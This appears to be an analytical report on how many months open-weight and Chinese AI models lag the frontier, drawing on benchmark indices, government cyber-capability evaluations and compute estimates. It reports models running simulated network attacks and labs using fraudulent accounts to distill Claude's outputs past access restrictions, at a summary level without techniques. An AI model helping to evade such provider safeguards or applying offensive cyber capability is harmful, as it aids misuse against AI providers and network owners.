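| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics, public) | 97 | 99 | 92 | 100 |
| GPQA Diamond (science, public) | 90 | 91 | 91 | 96 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software, public) | 74 | 75 | 79 | 81 |
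| PortBench (software, private) | 44 | 42 | 60 | 78 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (cyber, public) | 32 | 39 | 46 | 71 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning, semi-private) | 46 | not tested | 63 | 79 |

The obvious objection is that the result depends on the choice of tests. V4 Pro matched or beat Opus 4.6 on four of the nine benchmarks and came within five points on two more. It trailed by 14 to 17 points on the other three (PortBench, CTF-Archive-Diamond and ARC-AGI-2), two of which CAISI had built itself. With a different selection, DeepSeek could report a lag of two months.

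CAISI answers that it committed to its suite in advance and did not choose benchmarks by their results. This rules out picking the tests after seeing V4 Pro's scores, but the suite could still happen to favor American models. When CAISI evaluated three older DeepSeek models in September 2025, it found the largest gaps in software engineering and cyber tasks, which make up two fifths of the weight in the 2026 calculation. CAISI also has an interest in the outcome. In the announcement of the 2025 results, the Commerce Secretary declared that "American AI dominates".

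A better defence of the suite is that the other tests had become too easy. GPT-5.5 scored between 96 and 100 percent on all three mathematics benchmarks, so CAISI had to rely on harder tests. Poor hosting is also unlikely to explain the gap, since CAISI ran V4 Pro on chips it rented itself and reproduced DeepSeek's published result on GPQA Diamond. A smaller weakness is that CAISI estimated V4 Pro's score on the cyber benchmark from only some of the tasks.

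The two software tests come closest to a direct comparison of public and private questions. GLM-5.2 was 6 points behind GPT-5.5 on the public test, SWE-Bench Verified, and 36 points behind on the private one, PortBench. Training for the public test probably doesn't explain the whole difference, because the gap between two closed American models also shifted. Claude Opus 4.8 was 6 points ahead of GPT-5.5 on SWE-Bench Verified and 17 points behind it on PortBench. The tests evidently require somewhat different skills. SWE-Bench Verified consists of reported problems in existing code, while in PortBench a model rewrites a whole tool in another programming language.

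CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) rates GLM-5.2 about level with GPT-5.2, which came out in December 2025. GLM-5.2 came out in June 2026, so it trailed by about six months. Z.ai had placed the model's coding ability between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but CAISI found that it performed significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench.

The scores are weak evidence that the gap narrowed from eight months to six. On the eight benchmarks given to both models, GLM-5.2 beat V4 Pro by more than three points only on the cyber test. CAISI had also dropped ARC-AGI-2, one of the three tests on which V4 Pro had done badly, and added a cyber benchmark called ExploitBench. Without ARC-AGI-2, V4 Pro might well have been placed about six or seven months behind too.

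### Cyber capability

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tracked models' cyber skills since 2023. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) puts the lag at 4 to 7 months. AISI's internal tests had shown a lag of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

AISI gave each model five attempts at 70 short tasks. A person with a technical background but little security experience could typically solve the easiest 18, while the hardest 8 call for more than ten years of experience. GLM-5.2 did about as well at every level of difficulty as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro was comparable to Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. From the same results, the newsletter Import AI (2026) placed V4 Pro somewhere between Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, which would mean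 a lag of five to eight months.

The gap was larger on long tasks. In AISI's "cyber ranges", a model has to carry out a simulated attack on a computer network from start to finish without help. One of them, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, AISI estimates. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not at the cyber frontier even at release. V4 Pro therefore lagged the frontier by more than seven months on this test, longer than any lag in AISI's headline range.

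AISI gives the ranges less weight than the short tasks because it has only a few of them. It also can't tell whether a model that stalls lacks the cyber skill for the next step or can't keep a long plan going. Trouble with long plans would matter beyond cyber, because a project that wants AI to do its research needs models that can work alone for days. AISI's figures may slightly understate what open-weight models can do, since AISI made no special effort to get the best out of them.

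Using its own cyber tests, CAISI also found GLM-5.2 about level with Opus 4.6. So the American and British evaluators agree on a lag of about four months when they test the same model in the same field, at least on short tasks.

It is harder to judge how far Kimi K3 trails. Moonshot launched it on 16 July 2026, and the next day Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it had beaten Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in the Arena website's tests of front-end coding. A week later, UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) put its cyber capabilities significantly below those of the most recent leading models. Kimi K3 scored 32 percent on ExploitBench, compared with 24 percent for GLM-5.2 and an average of 76.2 percent for the best American models, according to *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability,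 study shows* (Shen, 2026). In The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the best American models.

The two institutes did not convert this into a lag in months, and their estimate of Kimi K3's overall cyber level has a wide margin of error because it comes only from ExploitBench's 41 tasks. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* describes the results as consistent with AISI's range of four to seven months, but they are consistent with other lags too. Kimi K3 completed all 32 steps of The Last Ones in one of ten attempts. Claude Mythos Preview, which AISI reported on in April, was the first model to do so, which puts the lag at about three months if measured by first completion. Kimi K3 had not yet reached the success rate of the most capable closed models, which complete all the steps in six or seven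 of ten attempts.

Epoch AI's Barry and Jaeho Lee measured the lag in cyber capabilities in October 2026, using a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index built from cyber tests. GLM-5.3 scored 160, between GPT-5.4 (157, released in March) and GPT-5.5 (162, released in April), so they put the lag at 6 to 7 months. By October the leaders, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 171. Epoch AI warns that some of these scores come from only a few tests.

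Barry and Lee's estimate of six to seven months is not directly comparable with the four months that AISI found on its short tasks, because Barry and Lee counted up to October, while AISI counts up to the open-weight model's release. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai was already offering GLM-5.3 to selected security partners in mid-August, and counting to that date gives a lag of four to five months. Z.ai's own results would suggest no lag on one benchmark, CyberGym, where it reported 84.5 percent, ahead of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

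### Whether the gap is growing

| Evaluator and date | Tests | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17-benchmark study, 2026 | 9 public benchmarks | Best available | 4 to 6 months |
| 17-benchmark study, 2026 | 8 private benchmarks | Best available | 8 to 10 months |
| CAISI, May 2026 | Five fields | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Four fields | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
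| CAISI, July 2026 | Cyber | GLM-5.2 | About 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Short cyber tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Short cyber tasks | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 5 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Long cyber task | GLM-5.2 | Almost 7 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Long cyber task | DeepSeek V4 Pro | More than 7 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Furniture assembly | Best available | About 7 months |
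| Barry and Lee, October 2026 | Cyber index | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

All of these lags are longer than the 93 days that Raschka counted for Kimi K3.1 Pro in December, and none reaches a year. Researchers disagree more about whether the gap is growing or shrinking. The 17-benchmark study found that it has grown since January 2025, while AISI found that it shrank in cyber between 2025 and mid-2026. SemiAnalysis, which divides the history of language models into three eras, also finds that followers are speeding up. In each era, open-weight models take half as long as in the previous one to catch up with the era's first closed model.

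CAISI's evidence for a growing gap is less clear than it may seem. Its May chart, which has separate trend lines for American and Chinese models, can be read as showing a widening gap. But CAISI wrote only that the American frontier tends to lead by roughly eight months, and its later estimate was lower.

Much of the disagreement is about the size of the gap in early 2025. In the 17-benchmark study, the gap was smallest at the release of DeepSeek-R1, which was about 4.3 months behind o1-preview. None of the study's benchmarks is mainly a cyber test. AISI found that the open-weight models of that year were 6 to 10 months behind in cyber, which fits CAISI's finding that DeepSeek's models were then weakest in cyber and software. By mid-2026 the gap was 4 to 6 months on the study's public benchmarks and 4 to 7 months on AISI's tests. Because the early 2025 gaps were so different, the gap could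 have grown on the public benchmarks and shrunk on AISI's tests.

Even the date when R1 caught up depends on the tests used. On SemiAnalysis's benchmarks for that era, R1 was still 12.1 points behind o1-preview in January 2025. An updated version closed the gap in May, 8.5 months after o1-preview's release. If 8.5 months is the starting point, the lag has not grown since. SemiAnalysis's own trend is also fragile. It rests on only three eras, and although Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months, GPT-5.2, which had scored higher on the same tests, stayed ahead of open-weight models for six months.

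The choice of method can change the measured lag by more than the trends in dispute. Switching from public to private benchmarks adds about four months in the 17-benchmark study. Switching from short to long cyber tasks adds almost three months for GLM-5.2, and counting to October instead of mid-August adds two for GLM-5.3. By comparison, AISI reports that each end of its range fell by only two to three months. Only a series from one evaluator, using the same method and tests throughout, can therefore show whether the lag is growing or shrinking.

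AISI's series comes closest, because AISI kept to a 70-task subset of its suite to compare new models with old ones. It is reasonable to conclude from the series that the cyber gap at release narrowed between 2025 and mid-2026, at least on short tasks. The case that the gap widened in general is weaker, because it depends on a low point around a single model that other tests show much further behind.

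Neither finding covers much of the second half of 2026. The 17-benchmark study predates GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3. AISI cautioned that GLM-5.2 had only matched closed models from February, before Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in cyber skill AISI had ever recorded. It added that GLM-5.2's result could not predict whether open-weight models would make similar jumps. The leading models have since improved again. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports results on a cyber range that is harder and better defended than The Last Ones. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, while the two newer models solved the range in every completed run. No open-weight model had solved it by that date.

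## How long particular leads lasted, from GPT-4 to the end of 2026

An average lag of six months could come from many leads of about that length, or from a few long leads and many short ones. The individual cases show which of these happened, and how long it took any other developer to match a new level of capability.

The scores Epoch AI published with its 2026 study of open-weight models are enough to work out how long most leads lasted. For each model that set a new high on the ECI, the table below gives the number of months until a rival released a model that scored at least as high. The GPT-4 row uses the slightly older scores from Epoch AI's US-China study.

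| Model that set the level | First closed American rival | First Chinese model | First open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | Claude 3 Opus, 11.7 months | Qwen2.5-72B, 18 months | Llama 3.1 405B, 16 months |
| o1-preview, September 2024 | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, 4.3 months | DeepSeek-R1, 4.3 months | DeepSeek-R1, 4.3 months |
| o1, December 2024 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 3.2 months | Qwen3-235B, 7.2 months | Qwen3-235B, 7.2 months |
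| o3, April 2025 | Grok 4, 2.8 months | Kimi K2.5, 9.4 months | Kimi K2.5, 9.4 months |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro, 3.4 months | Kimi K2.6, 8.4 months | Kimi K2.6, 8.4 months |

### GPT-4

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, and Anthropic matched it almost a year later with Claude 3 Opus, released on 4 March 2024. Claude 3 Opus scores 126.6 on the ECI and GPT-4 scores 125.8, with an interval at least ten points wide around each score. Google had announced Gemini 1.5 Pro in mid-February 2024, but the earliest version with its own ECI score dates from May. OpenAI had released GPT-4 Turbo in November 2023. That version has no score either, so Anthropic may have overtaken OpenAI in March 2024 or may only have caught up with its year-old model.

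Chinese developers took longer to match GPT-4. Epoch AI puts their lag at 14 months, counting DeepSeek-V2's near-tie with GPT-4 in May 2024 as a match. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B was clearly ahead of GPT-4 by September 2024, 18 months after GPT-4's release. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was clearly ahead by July.

The best ECI score rose only from 126 to 130 between March 2023 and June 2024, while rivals were catching up with GPT-4. According to SemiAnalysis, OpenAI built GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o to be cheaper and faster than GPT-4, not smarter. GPT-4's lead seems to have lasted so long because rivals needed a year or more to build any model of its class, not because OpenAI pulled further ahead.

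On SemiAnalysis's own benchmarks, open-weight developers were even slower in those years. They didn't match GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older and weaker OpenAI model, until Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024. On the ECI, Yi-34B from the Chinese start-up 01.AI had already passed GPT-3.5 Turbo in November 2023, by 117.3 to 116.6. SemiAnalysis tests only a few models from each era, so it may have missed an earlier match, but eight months is still a large difference between the two dates.

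### The reasoning models

DeepSeek's R1 passed o1-preview on the ECI in January 2025, 4.3 months after o1-preview's release. The lag was the same on several individual benchmarks. No closed American lab was clearly faster. A version of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking dated 21 January, one day after R1, passed o1-preview by less than half a point, and an unscored version from December may have passed it before R1 did. xAI's Grok 3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet followed in February. This is the only row in the table where a Chinese company kept up with the American followers.

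By then, however, o1-preview was no longer the frontier. OpenAI had brought the full o1 to ChatGPT on 5 December, and on 17 December it had released the version that Epoch AI tested, which scored three points higher than R1. Counting from 17 December, Google took 3.2 months to match that version. DeepSeek came within a point of it in May 2025 with an updated R1. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B was the first Chinese model to pass it, after 7.2 months, compared with the well-known 4.3 months that DeepSeek took to match o1-preview.

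The next lead lasted even longer. OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, four months after announcing it. Google came within a point of o3's score in June, and in July xAI's Grok 4 scored 147.4 to o3's 147.3. No Chinese model had surpassed o3 when Epoch AI finished its US-China study that winter. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 did so on 27 January 2026, 9.4 months after o3's release.

Even this date depends on the edition of the scores. DeepSeek-V3.2, released on 1 December 2025, first scored 144.6, more than two points behind o3. In the 2026 edition, it scores 146.5 and o3 scores 147.3. If a one-point difference counts as a tie, DeepSeek matched o3 in 7.5 months on the new scores, although it hadn't on the original ones.

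OpenAI opened another lead with GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. Google ended it after 3.4 months with Gemini 3 Pro, which scored more than three points higher. Two Chinese models, Kimi K2.6 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Max Preview, passed GPT-5 after 8.4 months, on 20 April 2026.

Seven to nine months is longer than the average lag of six months in early 2026, although both figures come from the same scores. They differ because the first counts forward from a leading model's release, while the second counts back from a follower's. Kimi K2.6 reached GPT-5's level 8.4 months after GPT-5's release and exceeded it by 1.6 points. The leaders did not pass Kimi K2.6's score until November, with Gemini 3 Pro, so Kimi K2.6 was five months behind when it was released. Followers who improve in large, infrequent steps usually overshoot like this, so the average lag understates how long a newly set level stays unmatched,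 in this case by about three months.

### Claude Fable 5 and Kimi K3

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. ProPakistani, a news site, reported that the model had an ECI score of 161, one point above GPT-5.5 Pro. That score put Anthropic in first place for the first time since June 2024. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 37 days later, and judging by its published results, Anthropic's lead already seemed to be over.

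scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, went through those results. Moonshot had reported 35 benchmarks. Kimi K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12. But 24 of the 35 tested vision or agentic work, and none tested cyber skills, biology or the handling of very long inputs. In Epoch AI's first tests on the FrontierMath problems, Kimi K3 did worse than GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old.

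scaling01 calculated a preliminary ECI of 155.5 for Kimi K3 from the scores available in the first days. This falls between GPT-5.3 Codex and GPT-5.4 Pro, so Kimi K3 was 4.4 to 5.3 months behind. The same method gives 1.2 to 1.6 months on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. scaling01 trusts the ECI more because agentic tasks and short coding problems make up 58 percent of the Artificial Analysis index. Epoch AI later raised Kimi K3's ECI to 157.3, still several points below Fable 5.

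Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, did catch Fable 5, at least on one broad index, and came out 4.9 months after it. By Sebastian Raschka's count, Claude Fable 5.1 was the first closed model to reach Kimi K3.1 Pro's score on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, at the start of September, so Kimi K3.1 Pro must have scored higher than the original Fable 5. The 4.9-month gap is short by the table's standards, but the table uses a different index, so the gap doesn't prove that Chinese developers have become faster.

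One forecast appears to have been too cautious. In July, scaling01 extended the trend in Chinese ECI scores and found that it would reach 161, the estimated score of Claude Mythos Preview, in March 2027. That would be 11 months after Anthropic launched Mythos Preview in April, with a 90 percent range of roughly 9 to 14 months. Moonshot's own trend would reach the same score in late December 2026. Fable 5 is about as capable as Mythos Preview on the ECI, and Moonshot passed Fable 5 on the Progress Index in early November, seven months after Mythos Preview's launch.

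### The contest between American labs

A closed American lab typically loses its lead over other closed American labs within weeks or a few months. Since GPT-4, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have each held the highest ECI score, though xAI led by only 0.2 points and for 29 days. After the GPT-4 period, the longest unbroken lead in Epoch AI's data was OpenAI's, which lasted 6.4 months, from the release of o1-preview in September 2024 to the release of Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025. Rivals matched o1-preview after 4.3 months, but OpenAI stayed ahead because it had released o1 by then.

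The lead changed hands much faster the following winter. OpenAI took first place from Gemini 3 Pro after 23 days. On 5 February 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic released GPT-5.3 Codex and Claude Opus 4.6, which scored less than a point apart. Google overtook both two weeks later with Gemini 3.1 Pro, and OpenAI overtook Google two weeks after that with GPT-5.4 Pro. OpenAI then led for three months, until Fable 5 overtook it. Releases were so frequent that the leader was often whoever had launched last. SemiAnalysis calculates that OpenAI and Anthropic together released a model every 51 days on average in this era, compared with every 120 and 213 days in the two previous eras.

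To see how far a lab has trailed, one can count the time since some other developer first beat its best score. The longest such lags between mid-2024 and May 2026 were these:

| Lab | Longest lag | Release that ended or cut it | Lag after that release |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2.8 months | o1-preview, September 2024 | None |
| xAI | 6.7 months | Grok 4, July 2025 | None |
| Google | 7.1 months | Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | None |
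| Anthropic | 7.3 months | Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 3.6 months |
| Meta | 18.8 months | Muse Spark, April 2026 | 2 months |

The row for xAI covers only the time from Grok-2 to Grok 4. Anthropic's figure is fragile because Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored only 0.1 points below o3. If the two models were equally capable, Anthropic trailed by 3.6 months in November 2025, and the release of Opus 4.5 that month cut the lag to nearly zero. The index may also have underrated Anthropic's models that autumn. SemiAnalysis writes that most experts date the start of the agentic era to Opus 4.5 because of its reliability, even though GPT-5.2 beat it on SemiAnalysis's own tests.

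Still, OpenAI's record is clearly better than the others'. Google and Anthropic have both fallen half a year or more behind it and then caught up, and the best Chinese models usually trail by about that much. Google's longest lag was the 7.1 months it took to match o3, and a Chinese lab matched o3 only two months after Google did.

Which American lab is ahead also depends on the field. In the autumn of 2026, GPT-6 Astra led the ECI with 166 points to Fable 5.1's 164. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that Astra set a record of 170 on the mathematics version of the index but scored 164 on the software version, where Fable 5.1 scored 167. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave both models tasks from Epoch AI's own work, such as designing graphics and planning research, and the two tied at 65 percent.

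A model can lead narrowly overall but widely in a single field. When Fable 5 was released, it was one ECI point ahead of GPT-5.5 Pro, a difference worth less than a month of progress. Its lead on a software engineering test was much larger. Mercor's *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead* (2026) reports that it solved 65.5 percent of the tasks at the first attempt, compared with 40.8 percent for GPT-5.5. The margin of error was about six points on each score.

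Fable 5's safety filters made its overall lead harder to measure. They sometimes blocked a test question, and the tester then had to record a failure or pass the question to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, says that Artificial Analysis fell back on Opus 4.8 for about 8 percent of the tasks in its Intelligence Index. The index probably understates what Fable 5 could do without the filters, though not what customers could get from it.

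### Eight days in November

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026. Epoch AI gave it 174 points, five more than the previous record, GPT-6 Astra's 169. Dividing that gap by the average pace of 14 points a year would have put Anthropic about four months ahead that week.

On launch day, Mollick (2026) assumed in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* that OpenAI and Google would soon release competing models. OpenAI responded with GPT-6.2 Astra, which it describes in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* as its new model for the hardest projects. By 17 November, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra topped the ECI with roughly equal scores, according to Hong (2026) in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* Anthropic's lead among released models had lasted at most eight days.

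OpenAI must have had GPT-6.2 Astra almost ready when Anthropic launched, because it can't have done four months of research in eight days. So the two companies were probably about level the whole time, and the five points mostly reflected who launched first. If OpenAI had launched first, the same calculation would have put it four months ahead.

The initial score gap was also less certain than it looked. GPT-6 Astra's score rose from 166 in Lee's analysis to 169 in Epoch AI's November figures, although the model hadn't changed. Fable 5.1's score had risen from 164 to 166 by Epoch AI's newsletter of 23 October. Revisions of two or three points are about half the size of Fable 5.2's initial lead.

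The two models are nearly tied but not interchangeable. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) compared them on 206 tasks from eleven fields, including chip design, biology and finance. It ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first overall but judged it bad at software engineering, and found Fable 5.2 smart but expensive.

This is the least encouraging case in the record for a careful project. If a lab had believed the four-month figure and decided to spend that time on safety work, a rival would have caught up within about a week. A score gap can also understate a lead, because a rival that has nothing ready may take much longer to catch up than the calculation implies.

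### Followers that fell back

Meta was close to the frontier in July 2024, when Llama 3.1 405B came within a point of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Its next major release was Llama 4 Maverick, in April 2025. Maverick scored 133.1 on the ECI, the same as DeepSeek V3 in December 2024 and almost seven points less than R1. It was 6.7 months behind the leaders when it came out, and Meta released nothing better for a year. By April 2026, the leaders had been above Maverick's level for almost 19 months.

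Meta then made up most of the distance with a single model, Muse Spark, which scored 155.1. The leaders had passed that level only two months earlier. Meta's best score had risen 22 points in a year, compared with an average of 14 for the frontier. Muse Spark is a closed model, so the open-weight developers who had relied on Llama gained nothing directly from it.

DeepSeek also lost ground after R1. On the ECI, it was about one month behind the best closed model in January 2025, 5.3 months behind when it updated R1 that May, and 7.5 months behind with V3.2 in December. The lag of the best Chinese model grew less because other Chinese companies at times overtook DeepSeek. Alibaba had the top Chinese score in the summer of 2025, DeepSeek regained it in December, and Moonshot took it in January 2026.

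The measured lag of "China" or "open-weight models" is therefore the lag of whichever company is doing best at the time. This is the right figure for judging how safe a lead is, because a leader with six plausible pursuers has to worry about the fastest of them, but it overstates how reliably any one company keeps up. Similarly, scaling01 suggests that the recent progress of Moonshot and Z.ai may look steep partly because they were singled out as the two companies whose risky bets had paid off.

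The French company Mistral was less than three months behind when it released Mistral Large 2 in July 2024, but almost eight months behind when it released Mistral Medium 3 in May 2025. Google had a milder setback in 2026. It held first place in February, but by July, according to scaling01, its trend on the Artificial Analysis index had dropped below those of the leading Chinese labs. In October, Gemini 4 Argon tied with Fable 5.1, and Epoch AI said Google was closer to the frontier than at any time since February.

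These cases suggest that capability does not spread by itself. For a year Meta had money, chips and nothing in its way, yet it fell further behind than any other lab in the table. But no leader benefited much when one follower failed, because another was always close behind.

### Whether anyone has led for a year

On a broad index, no developer has stayed a full year ahead of its closest rival since March 2023. OpenAI's lead with GPT-4 fell ten days short of a year. Its lead over Chinese and open-weight developers was well over a year, even if a near-tie counts as a match. OpenAI's lead is longer if measured from the end of GPT-4's training, which SemiAnalysis puts at 218 days before the model's release. Anthropic released a match, Claude 3 Opus, almost 19 months after that date, although Claude 3 Opus must also have existed for some time before its launch.

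It seems fair to count GPT-4 as the only lead of about a year. It is the oldest case in the table, from a time when few companies had tried to build a model of that size. Every later level in the table had a closed American rival within four and a half months and a Chinese rival within nine and a half.

All these figures measure how long followers took to match a level the leader had already reached, not how long they took to overtake the leader. A follower that stays eight months behind will match every model the leader makes without ever taking first place. Each time a Chinese lab matched an American model from 2024 or 2025, American labs had something better on the market, though GPT-4's first followers had less ground to make up. As of early December 2026, no Chinese or open-weight model had held the highest score on the ECI.

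MIRI's argument concerns how long rivals take to match the leader, rather than overtake it, because a careless project only has to reach the level at which an unaligned AGI becomes lethal. If the careful project reaches that level first and then stops to work on alignment, its rivals keep advancing toward the same level. GPT-4 is the closest thing in the record to a fixed target. But OpenAI was selling GPT-4 to the public the whole time, so rivals could study what it did. They would have less to learn from if a project kept its AGI secret.

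The cases also can't show whether a follower will eventually overtake the leader. scaling01 extended the trends of July 2026 and projected that Chinese models would pass American ones in late 2027 on the Artificial Analysis index, but never on the ECI. Anthropic had the steepest ECI trend, at 25 points a year with Mythos Preview and 18 without it, followed by Z.ai at 16 and OpenAI and Moonshot at about 14 each. Anthropic's best public score then rose by about 13 points in the five months from Fable 5 to Fable 5.2, faster than any of those trends, although part of the rise came from upward revisions to the scores.

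## Why followers catch up, and what could slow them

Past gaps predict future ones only if their causes persist. Those causes are puzzling, because the leaders have far more computing power, or compute, than many of the companies that keep catching up with them. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, combined, and OpenAI spent even more. Yet followers like these have stayed only months behind.

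### Catching up on a tenth of the compute

Final training runs account for a small share of AI developers' spending on compute. Epoch AI estimates that they made up 9.6 percent of the $5 billion OpenAI spent on compute for research and development in 2024. Most of the rest went on experiments. MiniMax and Z.ai, two of the followers, also spend most of their compute finding out what works. Final runs took up only 22.6 percent of MiniMax's $141 million and 12.3 percent of Z.ai's $216 million. So these followers evidently aren't catching up by using OpenAI's full recipe, which would let them skip the experiments and train the same models for about a tenth of the cost.

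Waiting helps followers more reliably. Chips improve, and researchers find methods that need less compute for the same result, so poorer developers can later afford capabilities that only the richest could reach before. Followers' budgets also grow in the meantime. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, OpenAI's compute spending is tripling every year and Anthropic's is quadrupling. Epoch AI guesses that the overall gap in compute between American and Chinese labs hasn't changed much, which would mean that Chinese budgets have grown at a similar pace.

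A simple calculation gives an idea of how much this explains. Suppose that a follower has 1/*k* of the leader's compute when the leader reaches some level. The follower's compute grows by a factor *g* each year, and the compute needed for that level falls by a factor *f* each year. The follower then gets there after *t* years, where

*t* = log *k* / log(*f* × *g*)

If a follower has a tenfold compute disadvantage, its compute triples every year, and the compute needed also falls threefold a year (an assumption for illustration), then *t* is 1.05 years, or nearly 13 months. The first Chinese models to pass GPT-5 were faster, doing so after 8.4 months. In that time, compute growth and falling compute requirements would have covered a factor of 4.7, leaving a factor of about two unexplained.

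Part of the remainder may come from the choice of companies. MiniMax and Z.ai have not usually been the top Chinese companies on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and some other Chinese developers have more money. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* puts Alibaba's planned AI investment at more than $53 billion over three years. That is far less than the $650 billion that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft plan to spend in one year, but no single lab gets all of that money. The AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* estimates that OpenAI has 5 to 10 percent of the world's advanced compute and DeepSeek barely 1 percent. The compute a country concentrates in one project matters more than its total, so China could catch up by pooling its chips even if it still had far fewer than the US.

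The leaders may also be further ahead than their benchmark scores indicate. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who has worked on open models, wrote in Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) that he was surprised the best closed models hadn't gained a larger lead, given the difference in compute. He thinks Chinese labs focus slightly more on benchmark scores than American labs do, and that closed models tend to be more robust than open models with similar scores. The longer lags on private tests are consistent with his view.

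### Knowing that it can be done

Followers could make up for a lack of chips with better ideas. Epoch AI doubts that they do on balance, although DeepSeek has published some notable methods for saving compute. The modern language model, the scaling laws that predict how models improve with compute, and reasoning models all came from Google and OpenAI. Testing a new idea often takes a lot of compute, and some ideas help more in larger training runs.

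Copying an idea is easier than discovering it, because once one lab has achieved something, its rivals know that the effort won't be wasted, and even a rough description narrows the search. Epoch AI's best example is RoseTTAFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, which a small academic team built within seven months of hearing about DeepMind's AlphaFold 2. The team knew the outline of DeepMind's design, but not the exact architecture or the training methods, which DeepMind published on the day RoseTTAFold came out. RoseTTAFold was less accurate, scoring about 80 percent on a standard measure, compared with about 90 percent for AlphaFold 2.

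OpenAI's reasoning models are a closer parallel. Several labs had their own versions within months of o1-preview. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek trained R1 with about 4 × 10^24 arithmetic operations, compared with a speculative 4 × 10^25 for o1. An Epoch AI author heard by word of mouth that Anthropic had reproduced the technique about two weeks after OpenAI announced it. If that is true, much of the delay before Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 was spent turning a known idea into a product.

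That time sets a minimum lag. A follower that understood everything about a new model on the day of its release would still need perhaps three months to train its own, while the leader moved on. Openness also helps the leaders, who read the papers that DeepSeek and academics publish. Epoch AI concludes that copied ideas can't make up for a tenfold difference in compute. That seems right for the Chinese labs, but American labs with similar budgets don't have such a gap between them, so a copied idea may be all that a rival needs.

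### Training on the leader's answers

Distillation is a more direct form of copying. A developer sends many questions to a stronger model, saves the answers (and the written-out reasoning, if it can get it), and trains its own model to produce similar text. In the original, stricter sense of the word, the developer trains its model on the probabilities that the stronger model assigns to every possible output, which companies do not show their customers.

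Anthropic made its first accusation in February 2026, saying in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with Claude. By September, the numbers in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) were much larger.

| Developer | Period | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
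| DeepSeek | Disclosed February 2026 | Over 150,000 |
| Moonshot | Disclosed February 2026 | Over 3.4 million |
| MiniMax | Disclosed February 2026 | Over 13 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April 2026 | Over 400,000 |
| Alibaba | May to July 2026 | Over 151 million |
| Moonshot | May to July 2026 | Over 23 million |
| Z.ai | 17 days in June and July 2026 | Over 3.4 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July 2026 | Over 12.1 million |

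OpenAI has made similar complaints. In February it told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions, Just Security reports. On 30 September it accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation, according to *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026). The NSA, CISA and FBI went further in a September 2026 advisory. They describe distillation as the core of six Chinese companies' development strategy and say that it significantly shortens their development times, but don't say by how much.

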